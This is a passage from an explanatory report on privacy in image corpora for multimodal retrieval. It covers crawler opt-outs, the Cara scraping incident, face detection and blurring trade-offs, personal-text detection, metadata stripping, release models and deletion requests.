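Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a shared robots.txt signal against AI training, but the signal doesn't cover looking up pages to answer a question. Google also says in its documentation that programs fetching a page at a user's request generally ignore robots.txt. This is defensible, since a browser doesn't check the file either, but a live-search agent can make dozens of requests for one question, which is closer to crawling than to a person opening a page.

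A signal may also fail to reach a curator who works through a search engine. Suppose the travel blog's owner allows search engines in order to attract visitors but blocks every known AI crawler. The search engine makes a preview of the clock-tower photograph and serves it from its own address. A curator's script that saves the preview never contacts the blog, so it receives neither the robots.txt file nor any tag on the original image. Such previews end up in datasets. CommonPool, for example, contains résumé previews from bing.net.

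### Refused downloads in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues also looked into why 21.4% of the addresses in their CommonPool sample, about 2.7 million, had failed in April 2025. Dead links made up 35.4%, while in 19.0% the server refused permission. That is 19.0% of the failures, not of the whole sample:

$$0.214\times 0.190\approx 0.041$$

Servers refused requests for about 4.1% of all the addresses, or roughly 520,000 images. An X-Robots-Tag stopped the downloader from saving another 51,000, or 0.4% of the sample.

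Some of the refused images opened normally when the researchers tried them by hand, which suggests that the servers had recognised the download tool as a crawler and blocked it. The researchers interpret the refusals as an explicit rejection of consent to scraping. That is probably right for some sites, but others may refuse requests for different reasons. For example, many sites stop their images from loading outside their own pages to save bandwidth, and their operators may have no view on AI. The audit can't distinguish between these motives.

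About 1.5 million of the failures came from websites where every sampled address failed. The most common of these sites, which accounts for 0.4% of CommonPool, now shows a login screen. If the screen was there when the curators built the dataset in 2023, the pictures may never have been public in the legal sense. If the owner added it later, people who had already downloaded the pictures would still have copies.

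If a website refuses a script's request for an image, a curator who disguises the script as an ordinary browser and tries again may be bypassing a barrier against scraping. Under Szpunar's approach, bypassing such a barrier makes the access unlawful. Leaving out the refused images would have made CommonPool about 4% smaller.

### What happened to Cara

Photographer Jingna Zhang launched Cara in 2023 as a platform for artists who didn't want AI companies to use their work. According to Creative Bloq's *The rise of Cara*, it automatically adds NoAI tags and offers Glaze, a tool that alters images to make them less useful for training. In PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026), Zhang explains that the site also had a robots.txt file disallowing AI scraping and technical defences against bots.

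People scraped it three times in August 2026 anyway. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找*, lists what they took:

| Date | Material taken |
|---|---|
| 13 August | About 12 million images |
| 15 August | About 9 million image addresses |
| 22 August | About 123,000 images, with names, locations, comments and posts |

Nanda (2026) reports in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* that the first scrape of Cara cost its founder a few thousand dollars in server fees. The person behind it called it a "fun project" and said it cost less than $10. The scraper later apologised and deleted the data, but by then somebody else with no scraping experience had copied the idea using AI tools.

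The second dataset appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Cara's requests to remove it failed. 林, citing Forbes, reports that Hugging Face replied that the dataset held only links to public works, not copies. LAION's developers had given a similar answer to the person with the leaked medical records. The reply is accurate, but a list of nine million working links saves the next scraper most of the work of finding the pictures.

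Supporters of the scrape argued that people who post pictures online should expect others to use them. In AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026), Cara's founder answers that "a door not being bank vault-strong isn't an invitation to violate". Even on the pro-AI forum where the scraper had boasted, some members called the scrape unethical, while others pointed out that Cara had promised protection it couldn't provide.

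Cara is an extreme case because its stance against AI seems to have attracted the first scraper. It is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary crawlers ignore a NoAI tag, and the tags may have kept out other companies without anyone reporting it. But the case shows that one person with a few dollars can defeat all these measures at once.

Cara had no quick legal remedy either. Nanda notes that scraping public data for AI training is not clearly illegal in the United States, and that guidance issued in Singapore in July 2026 lets developers scrape publicly available personal data without consent. Developers must look more carefully at data behind a paywall or registration page under that guidance, so a login screen may give a site more legal protection than a tag, but it would also hide the work from the clients many artists hope to attract. By late August, Cara had raised $70,000 for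 legal action.

The first scraper is now helping Cara's founder build Lantern, a tool to tell artists when their work appears in a public dataset. An artist would submit a fingerprint of each picture, and Lantern would compare it with newly published collections without storing the original. Its developers haven't announced which collections it will search or how accurate it is. Like a membership test, it could help photographers and people who post self-portraits more than it helps passers-by.

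## Detecting faces and personal text, then removing or blurring them

A curator who has downloaded a few thousand photographs can still remove people from them before building the index. Software has to find the faces first, and blurring can't protect anyone whose face the software misses.

### What a face detector reports

A face detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a face. The user sets a threshold, and the program discards every box that scores below it and blurs the rest. Suppose a detector gives the passing woman in the clock-tower photograph a score of 0.4 and the clock's dial 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the program blurs her face but not the clock. At 0.5 it blurs neither, and her face stays in the corpus. At 0.1 it blurs both, which spoils the picture for its purpose.

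Precision is the share of flagged images that show a face, and recall is the share of images with faces that the detector flags. Lowering the detection threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Recall matters more for privacy because a few false detections don't expose anyone.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, the paper that introduced CommonPool, ran the SCRFD detector with a threshold of 0.3 and checked its results by hand on 3,293 images. Precision was 75.87% and recall was 90.53%. In a collection of 100,000 images, 25,000 of them with faces, those percentages would give

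$$\text{missed}=25{,}000\times(1-0.9053)\approx 2{,}370$$

$$\text{flagged wrongly}=25{,}000\times 0.9053\times\left(\frac{1}{0.7587}-1\right)\approx 7{,}200$$

About 2,370 images would keep an undetected face, and the software would flag about 7,200 faceless images.

The estimate of false alarms is less reliable than the estimate of missed faces, because precision depends on how common faces are in the collection. SCRFD classified 93.87% of the test images correctly. Combined with its precision and recall, this implies that 528 of the images had faces, of which SCRFD caught 478 and missed 50, and that it raised 152 false alarms among the other 2,765. Only 16% of the test images had faces, and 5.5% of the faceless ones set off a false alarm. At that rate, 75,000 faceless images would produce about 4,100 false alarms, not 7,200. Recall doesn't depend on how common faces are, but the test included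 only 50 misses, so the true recall could be anywhere between about 88% and 93%.

In a corpus of 5,000 bird pictures, 85 of them with a human face, the same detector would catch about 77 of the 85 and raise about 270 false alarms. Most of its flags would be wrong, but a person could check them all in half an hour. Animals may add to the false alarms. Yang and colleagues inspected 50 ImageNet pictures of gorillas and found that Rekognition had marked 32 human faces that weren't there.

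Hong and colleagues later confirmed that SCRFD had missed faces in 854 of 100,000 images, and from this count they estimated over 100 million misses across CommonPool. If about a fifth of the 100,000 images showed a face, a recall of 90.53% would predict more than twice as many misses, about 1,900. The two teams counted misses differently. Gadre and colleagues counted an image as a failure if SCRFD missed any clearly visible face, while Hong and colleagues left out images in which it missed only some of the faces.

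Rekognition's results suggest roughly 1,550 such images, and the audit doesn't report a manual check of them. If 59% of them contained a real missed face, the same share as in the images the team checked, the total would rise to about 1,770, close to the prediction.

### Which faces detectors miss

Small faces are the easiest to miss, partly because Gadre and colleagues saved computing time by shrinking every picture to fit a square of 224 by 224 pixels before running SCRFD. A face 20 pixels wide in a picture 512 pixels wide shrinks to about 9 pixels. This was understandable with 12.8 billion pictures, but a curator with 5,000 can run the detector on full-size pictures and run a second detector as well. On the same test images, Rekognition had a recall of 93.75% and a precision of 86.09%.

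Hong and colleagues compared 400 pictures in which SCRFD had detected the face with 400 in which it had missed the face. The missed faces were smaller, the pixels were darker on average, and the people were younger by Rekognition's estimate. Dark pixels can come from a shaded street as well as from dark skin, so this comparison doesn't establish a racial bias, although the team cites earlier work that found one in other detectors. Gadre and colleagues had tested SCRFD for bias on FairFace, a set of portraits labelled by demographic group, and it found the central face in every picture. This result is reassuring only for large faces in the middle of the frame, because incidental faces are usually small and off to one side.

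The missed faces also include those of people who could be seriously harmed by exposure. Of the audit's 139 pictures that combined a face with a full name and a term for religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, only 119 came with a face box, so the default download would leave the other 20 unblurred.

People can correct some, but not all, of a detector's mistakes. Yang and colleagues chose 20 ImageNet categories that they expected to be difficult and inspected 50 images from each. Rekognition missed an average of 2.15 faces per category, and 0.95 were still missing after paid online workers corrected its bounding boxes. In the volleyball pictures, the number of missed faces fell from ten to five.

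### Removing pictures that show a face

The simplest method is to remove every image in which software detects a face. Zhu, Hessel and colleagues (2023) did this for *Multimodal C4*, a training dataset of web pages with their text and images in sequence. They released a full version with 571 million images and a "fewer faces" version with 375 million.

Running RetinaFace, an accurate face detector, on hundreds of millions of images would have taken too much computation, so the team trained a simpler model to predict its results. They ran RetinaFace on 60,000 images and recorded only whether it found a face in each. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict that result from the image's CLIP embedding. They set the cut-off so that the model caught 95% of the images in which RetinaFace had found a face. The 95% measures agreement with RetinaFace, which also makes mistakes.

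The team checked 912 random images that had passed the filter. Of these, 23 (2.5%) arguably showed a mostly unobscured face. Twelve of the 23 showed faces too small or too blurred by movement to recognise, such as a distant crowd in which each face covered three by four pixels. Six showed a plausibly identifiable face: two models in advertisements, some politicians giving a speech, two partly hidden faces, and a passer-by in the background of a city photograph.

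Six in 912 is a low rate, as the team says. At that rate, a corpus of 5,000 images would contain about 33 identifiable people, and the 375 million images of the filtered dataset would contain about 2.5 million, although an estimate based on six cases is very rough. The filter is also likely to miss passers-by, because a small face at the edge of a picture of a city probably changes the picture's CLIP embedding very little. A detector that searches for faces one region at a time suits a landmark corpus better.

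The filter discarded 34% of the images. In a separate hand check of 836 images from the full dataset, 28.3% had a recognisable face, so the filter probably also discarded a fair number of harmless pictures. This matters little for training, where one picture of a bridge can replace another, but it matters more for retrieval, where the corpus may have only one good picture of a particular bridge.

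### How blurring works

Blurring keeps the picture and hides the face. Yang and colleagues used a version of Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, giving nearby pixels more weight than distant ones. Blurring only the inside of a box would leave a hard edge, so they worked in four steps:

1. Make a mask $M$ the size of the image $I$, with the value 1 inside the face boxes and 0 elsewhere.
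2. Blur the whole image to get $I_{\text{blurred}}$.
3. Blur the mask in the same way to get $M_{\text{blurred}}$, which now falls gradually from 1 to 0 around each box.
4. Mix the blurred and original images, using the blurred mask as the recipe.

$$I_{\text{new}}=M_{\text{blurred}}\cdot I_{\text{blurred}}+(1-M_{\text{blurred}})\cdot I$$

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the original image and 120 in the blurred one. If it lies in the middle of the face, the mask is 1, so the pixel becomes 120. If it lies at the edge of the box, the mask is about 0.5, so it becomes about 160. If it lies far from the face, it stays at 200. The soft edge looks better, but some original detail survives just inside the box, so the box should be a little larger than the face.

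Yang and colleagues also tried overlaying, which fills the box with plain grey. This removes everything inside the box, whereas blurring leaves some information behind.

### What blurring does to accuracy

To measure the effect on accuracy, Yang and colleagues trained 15 neural networks to name the object in ImageNet pictures, using the original, blurred and overlaid images in turn. Blurring lowered the share of pictures for which the network's first guess was right by an average of 0.7 percentage points, from about 70%. The share for which the right answer was among its top five guesses fell by 0.4 points, from 89.1%. Overlaying lowered the two shares by 0.9 and 0.7 points, respectively.

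The loss was much larger for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. Top-five accuracy fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. The loss also grew with the area blurred, from 0.3 points in categories where blurring covered less than 1% of the picture to 4.0 points where it covered 8% or more.

Networks trained on blurred pictures also did well when the team retrained them for other tasks. They scored 79.3 at detecting objects in a standard set of photographs, compared with 79.4 for networks trained on the originals, and were no worse at detecting people.

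Gadre and colleagues made a similar comparison with CLIP models trained on two selections from CommonPool. Blurring lowered ImageNet accuracy from 20.9% to 19.6% for one selection and from 28.7% to 28.2% for the other. Average scores across their full set of tests fell by 0.3 points for both. They call the effect negligible, which is fair for the averages, but the first ImageNet drop is a relative loss of 6%. They also warn that blurring could do more harm when a model has to generate faces.

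### What blurring does to retrieval

These experiments measure what a model learns from blurred pictures, but retrieval depends on whether a blurred picture still comes up for the right query. Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher (2026) tested this directly in *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval*, and write that nobody had studied it systematically before. Their motivation was a system that police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg use to compare a suspicious identity document with documents from closed cases. Data protection law requires the police to anonymise the stored documents.

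The team trained an image encoder, DINOv2, on original pictures and used each picture as a query. They treated the top 5% of the results as the right answer, altered the stored pictures, and searched again with the same queries. They scored the new ranking by average precision:

$$\text{AP}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}P(k)\,\Delta r(k)$$

Here $P(k)$ is the share of the first $k$ results that belong to the original top 5%, and $\Delta r(k)$ is the increase in recall at position $k$. The score is higher when those pictures rank near the top. It is averaged over all queries and multiplied by 100, so it would be 100 if every search still ranked the original top 5% ahead of everything else.

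| Stored pictures | Pixelated | Blurred | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity portraits, faces altered | 73.2 | 67.3 | 31.0 |
| Documents, a quarter of text regions altered | 71.5 | 85.4 | 55.4 |
| Documents, all text regions altered | 34.6 | 50.5 | 28.0 |
| Police identity documents, all faces, text and barcodes altered | 65.7 | 50.8 | 43.2 |

Pixelating replaces the region with coarse squares, and masking covers it completely. Masking did worst in every row of the results table, and which of the other two methods did better depended on the material. The more text the team altered, the more the results changed, which is a good reason to hide only the name and account number on a form, not the printed headings.

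These figures measure agreement with the earlier results, not correctness. If a search for a tower returns a different but equally good photograph of it, the score falls even though the user loses nothing. The portraits are also close to a worst case, because a celebrity's face takes up much of the picture. A passer-by might fill half a percent of a street scene. Blurring passers-by would probably change the results of a landmark search very little, but nobody seems to have measured this.

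Chen and colleagues also retrained the encoder on altered pictures. On the portraits and ordinary documents, the encoder trained on originals always agreed best with the original results, though it had an advantage because it had produced those results itself. Still, the experiment gives a curator no reason to retrain an encoder just because the corpus contains blurred faces.

The curator should blur any faces in a picture before computing its embedding, because an embedding of the original would still reflect them.

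### What remains after blurring

The score of 67.3 for portraits with blurred faces also suggests a remaining privacy risk, because the encoder could still find many of the same pictures without a clear face, presumably from hair, clothes and background. Even when faces were completely masked, a simple classifier that compared embeddings could tell men from women 84% of the time.

People are also recognisable by their bodies and clothes. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) found that blurring faces had a surprisingly small effect on the performance of systems that match pictures of the same pedestrian. A neighbour might also recognise a woman in a blurred photograph by her coat and shopping bag. Yang and colleagues accept that blurring offers no formal guarantee of privacy, and worry that people will assume it does.

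Software can sometimes identify a person from the blurred face itself. Aufschläger and colleagues cite an experiment that retrieved the right identity for 95.9% of blurred celebrity portraits. Those portraits were large and clear before blurring, so a small face in a crowd should be much harder to match. Still, the result favours solid covering for any face big enough to recognise. On ImageNet, solid covering would have lowered accuracy by only 0.2 or 0.3 points more than blurring.

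Publishing the coordinates of detected faces can undermine blurring. CommonPool's table lists these coordinates, and its download program uses them to blur the faces on the user's computer. Hong and colleagues point out that anyone can use the same coordinates to extract the faces. The face locations that Yang and colleagues released for ImageNet carry the same risk. A curator who stores the images can avoid this problem by blurring them before release and keeping the coordinates private.

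### Finding personal text

Optical character recognition (OCR) extracts text from an image, and a second program then searches that text and the caption for names and numbers. Presidio, the Microsoft tool used in the CommonPool audit, combines pattern matching with name recognition. Pattern matching searches for strings in a fixed format, such as the nine digits of a US social security number, grouped as three, two and four. Name recognition uses a language model to classify a word such as "Florence" as a woman or a city based on the surrounding words.

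Both methods make many mistakes on web images. A part number can have the same form as an identity number. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so software can reject about nine in ten random strings, but many kinds of number have no such check digit. The text Presidio analyzes also includes any misreadings by the OCR program.

The totals from the audit's sample of 12.8 million entries show how impractical it would be to delete everything Presidio flags:

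| Type of information | Flagged captions | Images with flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Address | 370,000 | 1.4 million |
| Email address | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Financial account or card | 1,800 | 1,200 |

Deleting every image with a flagged name would remove about a third of the pictures that downloaded successfully. Many flags were false, and many real names are harmless or useful, such as an architect's name in a corpus about buildings. Curators would do better to review the flagged images, starting with the rarer types of flag, where a true match does the most damage. At the audit's rates, a corpus of 5,000 images would have well over a thousand flags for names but probably one or none for financial details.

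A newer approach is to have a multimodal model find the private text in one step. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, fine-tuned Kosmos-2.5 for this. The user defines what counts as private in the instruction, for example names and email addresses but not dates. The model returns a box around each match, and a program fills the box with the colour at its top-left corner. The F1 score was above 0.93 for most types of information.

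The test was easier than real life, however. The team made its images by printing four to ten invented details onto photographs and medical scans in six common typefaces. A name on a creased parcel label, half turned from the camera, is much harder to read. On the same images, Presidio's boxes mostly overlapped the true ones by about 1% or less, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes together covered. Presidio may have scored so low because it couldn't handle this artificial format at all, so the result is a poor guide to how it would do on a scanned form.

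### Stripping Exif metadata

Exif metadata is much easier to deal with because it sits in labelled fields, and the curator can delete them all without deciding which are sensitive. Saving the picture again without its metadata removes the coordinates, the time and the camera owner's name, and leaves the visible image unchanged. The program should first apply any rotation recorded in the metadata, or some photographs will appear sideways.

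Stripping metadata from the image files isn't enough if the curator has already copied it elsewhere. CommonPool's download program makes such a copy, so a user who cleaned only the image files would still have the coordinates. The "Artist" field may be worth keeping because it often contains a photographer's full name, which a Creative Commons licence may require as credit. The curator can move the name to a separate licence record, where a retriever won't pass it to the model with every answer.

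### Editing out contextual clues

A picture with no faces, text or metadata can still reveal where it was taken. Two systems from 2026 use multimodal models to look for location clues and edit them. They come from research on street images and photo sharing, not retrieval.

Jin and colleagues designed VeilLens for people who want to check a photograph before they post it. GPT-5 examines the picture and lists details that could reveal private information, such as "city gate with dark stone arch". A detector finds each detail, a second program traces its outline, and an image generator replaces it with something less revealing. GPT-5 then checks the result, and if it can still infer too much, the process repeats. The user chooses how much to reveal, such as the region but not the city, and can reject any edit.

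On the 500 dashcam images from European cities, VeilLens cut the share that Gemini 3.1 Pro could place within half a kilometre from 40.2% to 14.6%. Blurring only the text lowered it to 37.6%, which suggests that the model relied mostly on other clues. Asking the image generator GPT-Image-2 to make the whole picture safe in one step did nearly as well, at 17.4%, but changed almost every pixel, while VeilLens changed about a fifth of them.

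In a test on 100 images, repeating the process reduced the share located within one kilometre from 29% to 13% after one round, 8% after two and 5% after three. But approximate locations still often leaked. After the default editing, Gemini 3.1 Pro could still place 36.4% of the 500 images within ten kilometres and 52.8% within a hundred.

The team also tested VeilLens on 500 pictures with a wider range of private details. A model rated the risk in each picture from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.314 to 0.161. VeilLens left about half of these pictures unchanged, but it repainted much of the scene when it had to hide something large. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 may miss clues, that the edits can distort a picture, and that the default version sends the original to an outside company. A curator worried about strangers' privacy would need to consider that last risk, although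 a model on the curator's own machine could replace GPT-5.

A more basic difficulty for a landmark corpus is that the landmark that reveals a photo's location, such as a stone gate, is also the reason for including the photo. A curator could use this kind of tool to hide a house number or a name badge, but would have to stop it from removing the landmark.

### Replacing people with synthetic ones

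An image generator can also replace a person with someone who doesn't exist. Aufschläger and colleagues replace whole people, since clothes and build can identify someone as well as a face can. Their system finds each person and has a model describe the pose, build and activity, but not the clothes. The system then picks new clothing colours at random and generates a new figure in the same pose. It also blurs number plates. A group of AI agents then searches for other identifying details in up to three rounds.

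To test the result, the team trained a program to match pictures of the same pedestrian. Given an original photograph, the program's first match was the right person 62.4% of the time when the collection was unaltered, and 16.9% of the time when the people in it were synthetic. Heavy blurring lowered the rate to 9.4% but damaged the pictures far more. DeepPrivacy2, an older replacement method, lowered it to 8.6%, also with worse picture quality. The team accepts that acquaintances may still recognise someone from their pose and build, which the system is designed to keep.

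The agents did worse on a set of photographs in which people had marked every private area. They found only 25.85% of the private pixels, while a conventional detector trained for the task found 78.02%. They struggled with faces and bodies, among other things, so the team recommends leaving those to specialised detectors. In 1,525 street scenes, the agents found 1,107 details that the first stage had ignored, mostly markings on vehicles and text on signs. Nobody has checked how many of these were really private, and in one example the system repainted a police car.

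The full process took 133.5 seconds per image on a machine with two graphics processors. At that speed, 5,000 images would take nearly eight days, and CommonPool would take about 54,000 years.

Replacing only the faces is a smaller change. *DisguisOR* (2023), a system for video of operating theatres, puts artificial faces on the staff. Face detectors still found these faces accurately, whereas blurring, pixelating or blackening made detection much worse. This helps anyone who wants to train a detector on anonymised recordings. The realistic faces reduced image quality somewhat.

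A retrieval corpus rarely needs its faces to be detectable, and replacing them with convincing synthetic ones creates a problem that blurring avoids, because readers can't see that the picture has been altered. If a user asks who attended the opening of a bridge, the system could return a photograph of people who were never there. The curator would need to label such pictures, and the system would need to include the label with its answer. A synthetic face could also happen to resemble a real person.

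### When a corpus can do without faces

If a curator removed every image with a face, the loss would depend mainly on the corpus's subject. In ImageNet, 784 of the 1,000 categories would keep at least three-quarters of their pictures, but 106 would lose more than half, and a category such as bridegrooms would nearly disappear. The remaining pictures would also be less typical. A corpus might keep pictures of violins in display cases but lose those of people playing them, so it would have no picture for a user who asks how to hold the bow.

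Removal therefore works well for buildings, products, animals and plants, especially if the curator can find a second photograph without anyone in it. For the clock tower, a picture another tourist took at an earlier hour is better than any blur, because it doesn't include the woman whose coat could identify her. The sources that leave people out from the start take this approach further.

When it matters that people appear in a photograph but not who they are, covering their faces usually preserves more useful information than removing the picture. A market still looks busy, and a violinist's hand position is still visible. A curator can easily check the effect by running the same questions on the original and altered collections and comparing the answers before deleting the originals.

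Some questions need a picture that shows a face. A user who asks what a particular prime minister looked like needs that person's portrait, and the curator can decide to include it. Questions about fitting a breathing mask or playing the harmonica also need a visible face, but the face can be anyone's, so the curator can commission pictures of someone who has agreed to be photographed.

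## Storing, sharing and deleting the images

Filtering and blurring will usually miss a few people, and some of them may later ask the curator to delete their pictures. How much the curator can do about these requests depends largely on how the corpus was released.

### Four ways to release a corpus

Suppose the university laboratory has finished its benchmark of 5,000 landmark photographs, and one still shows the woman with the shopping bag. The laboratory could publish the image files, a URL table (a list of image addresses with captions) or only the embeddings. It could instead keep everything on its own server and give access to researchers who apply.

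| Release | Who can see her face | If the blog deletes the photograph | Can others repeat the experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image files | Anyone who downloads the corpus | The corpus keeps its copy | Yes, exactly |
| URL table | Anyone who fetches the picture while the address works | New downloads fail, but earlier copies and the caption remain | Less well each year |
| Embeddings only | Nobody directly | The embedding remains | The search, but not the answers |
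| Access on request | Approved researchers | The laboratory's copy remains until staff delete it | Yes, if approved |

Publishing the files is best for science and worst for the woman, because the laboratory can't recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

A team can share embeddings without sharing the photographs. Other teams can then check which entries a query retrieves, but they can't reproduce a multimodal model's answers because they don't have the retrieved photographs to give it. Embeddings also aren't anonymous. Someone who already has a photograph can compute its embedding with the same encoder and look for a match, and software can sometimes reconstruct an approximate picture or text from an embedding.

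A laboratory that shares the pictures only on request can keep a list of everyone who has them and require those people to delete an image when asked. It could go further and run other teams' systems on its own server, so that no pictures leave the building. However, somebody has to handle applications for years, and the laboratory could turn away its critics.

A small team could publish the pictures that show nobody identifiable and restrict access to the rest.

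### What a URL table leaves behind

A curator who shares only a URL table distributes no pictures, but most experiments need them, so each user has to copy them again, as with CommonPool. If 100 teams did this with a 5,000-image benchmark, websites would receive 500,000 requests, and the curator would have no control over the 100 resulting copies.

The table's main advantage is that once an image is deleted at the source, later users cannot download it, and the curator need not act. Such deletions also make experiments harder to repeat. At CommonPool's rate of failure, a 5,000-image benchmark would lose more than 1,000 images in about two years, and the losses might not be random. The CommonPool images that Hong and colleagues could not download had slightly more detected faces on average than those they could. People may be quicker to take down pictures of themselves, but the difference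 was small and could have other causes.

When a website deletes a photograph, the caption stays in the table. If a news site takes down a photograph whose caption names a child and her illness, the table still contains her name and illness. In CommonPool, images whose captions mentioned an invoice, a credit card or a social security number failed to download slightly more often than average. The table may therefore still describe some sensitive documents that their hosts have removed.

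The old address can also help someone find a deleted picture. Hong and colleagues looked up 1,000 failed addresses in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, and found records for 21.3% of them. A record doesn't guarantee that the archive saved the picture itself.

The curator publishes the captions, URLs and metadata, and so remains responsible for them no matter who hosts the images. A curator who chooses to share a table of URLs should check its text as carefully as the images, and delete the whole row when an image must be removed.

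### Working through a deletion request

Suppose a friend of the woman recognises her in the benchmark, and she writes to the laboratory. The GDPR gives her a right to request erasure, but taking a picture out of a retrieval system involves more than deleting one file. The staff could work through these steps:

1. Block the entry from search results while they look into the request.
2. Find every copy and near-copy of the photograph.
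3. Delete the image file, its thumbnail, any resized or blurred versions, the caption, any description a model wrote, and the embeddings of both picture and text.
4. Delete cached answers and conversation records that contain the picture or describe her.
5. Make sure that backups can't bring the picture back.
6. Tell everyone who downloaded the corpus.
7. Search with the original photograph and caption to confirm that the entry no longer comes up.

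The second step is hard because the corpus may contain the photograph under two addresses. Perceptual hashes can find resized and recompressed copies. If the bits of a 64-bit hash were as random as coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would fall within the 6-bit threshold that Ren and colleagues used for MemLens with probability

$$\frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{i=0}^{6}\binom{64}{i}\approx 4.5\times10^{-12}$$

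Real photographs share patterns, such as a bright sky above dark ground, which makes false matches more common. In a corpus of 5,000 images, staff could easily check the matches by eye.

A heavily cropped copy can have a very different hash from the original, so staff can look for crops by using the woman's photograph as a query and checking the 50 or so most similar images. This may also find another tourist's picture from the same afternoon, showing her from a different angle. Face recognition could automate the search, but it would require making a biometric template of her when she has asked for less of her data to be kept.

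Some indexes only hide a deleted embedding and keep its numbers until the next rebuild, so the laboratory should rebuild the index and then delete the old one.

Removing one picture from a compressed backup is often impractical. The laboratory can instead let old backups expire on a fixed date and keep a list of deleted entries so that it can remove them again after restoring a backup. The list should include each picture's hash and address, or the next crawl may collect the picture again.

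Notifying downloaders is the least reliable step. If $N$ people each independently delete their copy with probability $p$, the chance that every copy disappears is $p^N$. With 100 downloaders and 95% compliance, that chance is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$, and on average five copies remain. The notice should identify the entry by number and not describe the woman. Even so, anyone with both versions of the corpus can compare them and see which pictures are missing. Releasing several deletions together makes it harder to tell which one someone requested.

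### Deleting from a datastore and from a model

If the laboratory had trained a model on the photograph, deleting the file would leave the photograph's influence in the model's weights. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) gave an early account, for text, of the advantage of keeping such material in a separate datastore. They trained a language model on public-domain and permissively licensed writing, and put riskier text, such as copyrighted books and private emails, in a datastore that the model used only when making predictions.

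Their more successful version blends two predictions of the next word:

$$P(y\mid x)=\lambda P_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)P_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)$$

$$P_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)\propto\sum_{(k,v)\in\mathcal D,\;v=y}w(k,x)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is a possible next word. $P_{\text{LM}}$ is the trained model's prediction, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. $P_{\text{kNN}}$ comes from the datastore $\mathcal D$, where each entry pairs a passage $k$ with the word $v$ that followed it. The weight $w$ is larger when $k$ resembles $x$ more closely. Deleting an entry removes its term from the sum, so the entry can't affect any later prediction. $P_{\text{LM}}$ has no separate term for each training example.

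A second version adds retrieved passages to the model's input, as most RAG systems do. It has the same guarantee but helped less. On kinds of text that were mostly missing from the training data, it closed 27% of the gap with Pythia, a similar-sized model trained mostly on riskier text, while the blended version closed 91%.

Min and colleagues measured the effect of an opt-out by testing how well the blended version predicted each Harry Potter book, with and without the other six in the datastore. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity averaged 17.4 with no datastore and 12.9 when the datastore included the other six books. Replacing those books with other text raised it to 16.5, undoing 80% of the improvement.

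Pythia scored 10.1 with no datastore, presumably because its training data included the books. If an operator attached a datastore of Harry Potter books to Pythia and later deleted them, Pythia would still predict the books well. Likewise, deleting the clock-tower photograph from a corpus doesn't change what the system's multimodal model learned from it in training, so the guarantee covers only the datastore. This gap is probably small for a passer-by in one little-known picture, but it could matter for someone whose portrait appears on hundreds of websites.

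Min and colleagues tested only text, though they suggest that a similar design could work for image generators. They also accept that a system can still copy an entry while it is in the datastore.

A retrieval operator can grant one person's deletion request and keep the rest of the system, but removing an example from a trained model is much more work. The surest method is to retrain the model without it, and even the small models in this study each took 128 graphics processors to train. Other techniques try to remove the example's influence without full retraining, but Min and colleagues object that these lack built-in guarantees and are hard to scale. A company can also discard the model. Clarifai, which makes image-analysis tools, says it deleted 3 million photographs that it received from the dating site OkCupid in 2014, along with any AI systems trained on them. It did so after a settlement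 involving the US Federal Trade Commission, according to AI Directory.

### Takedown in practice

Ren and colleagues set a seven-day limit for removing reported images from MemLens, which is shorter than the month the GDPR normally allows for a response. They can meet this limit because they distribute the files themselves.

The team releases MemLens with frozen version tags so that researchers can repeat a past test on exactly the same data. If it removes a picture only from the newest version, anyone can still download it from an earlier one. The team describes its takedown process but doesn't explain how it would handle older versions, or whether it would tell people who already have the files.

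Honouring a removal in every version would do the benchmark very little harm. MemLens has 789 questions, so dropping one changes a model's overall accuracy by at most about 0.13 percentage points. Often the team could replace the image and keep the question. It could swap one background image for another, and even a picture needed to answer a question may have a substitute if it shows something like a famous bridge. A photographed receipt is harder to replace because the answer may depend on its prices, but the team could cover the customer's name.

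One of LAION-5B's developers instead referred the person with the leaked medical records to the hosting website. This was partly good advice, because once the host deletes the file, people using any URL table that lists it can no longer download it from that address. Deleting LAION's row would have left the records online. But the host may be slow, unreachable or unwilling, and the records may be on several sites. Only LAION could remove the address and caption from its own table, and it was clearly able to remove rows, since it later removed links to photographs of children that Human Rights Watch had reported.

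People who find their photograph in a retrieval corpus usually need it deleted from both the corpus and the original site. Arntz (2026), in *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service*, similarly advises people who find themselves in a people-search tool to save the address and screenshots, ask the search service to delist the picture, and ask the original site to remove it. A corpus curator could help by forwarding the deletion request to the original site.

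### Search tools that help both sides

Most people in a corpus will never ask for their images to be deleted because they don't know they are in it. With a search tool such as CLIP retrieval, a woman could look for photographs of herself by typing a description such as "woman with a shopping bag by a clock tower". An abusive former partner who knew where she shopped could use the same tool to search for her.

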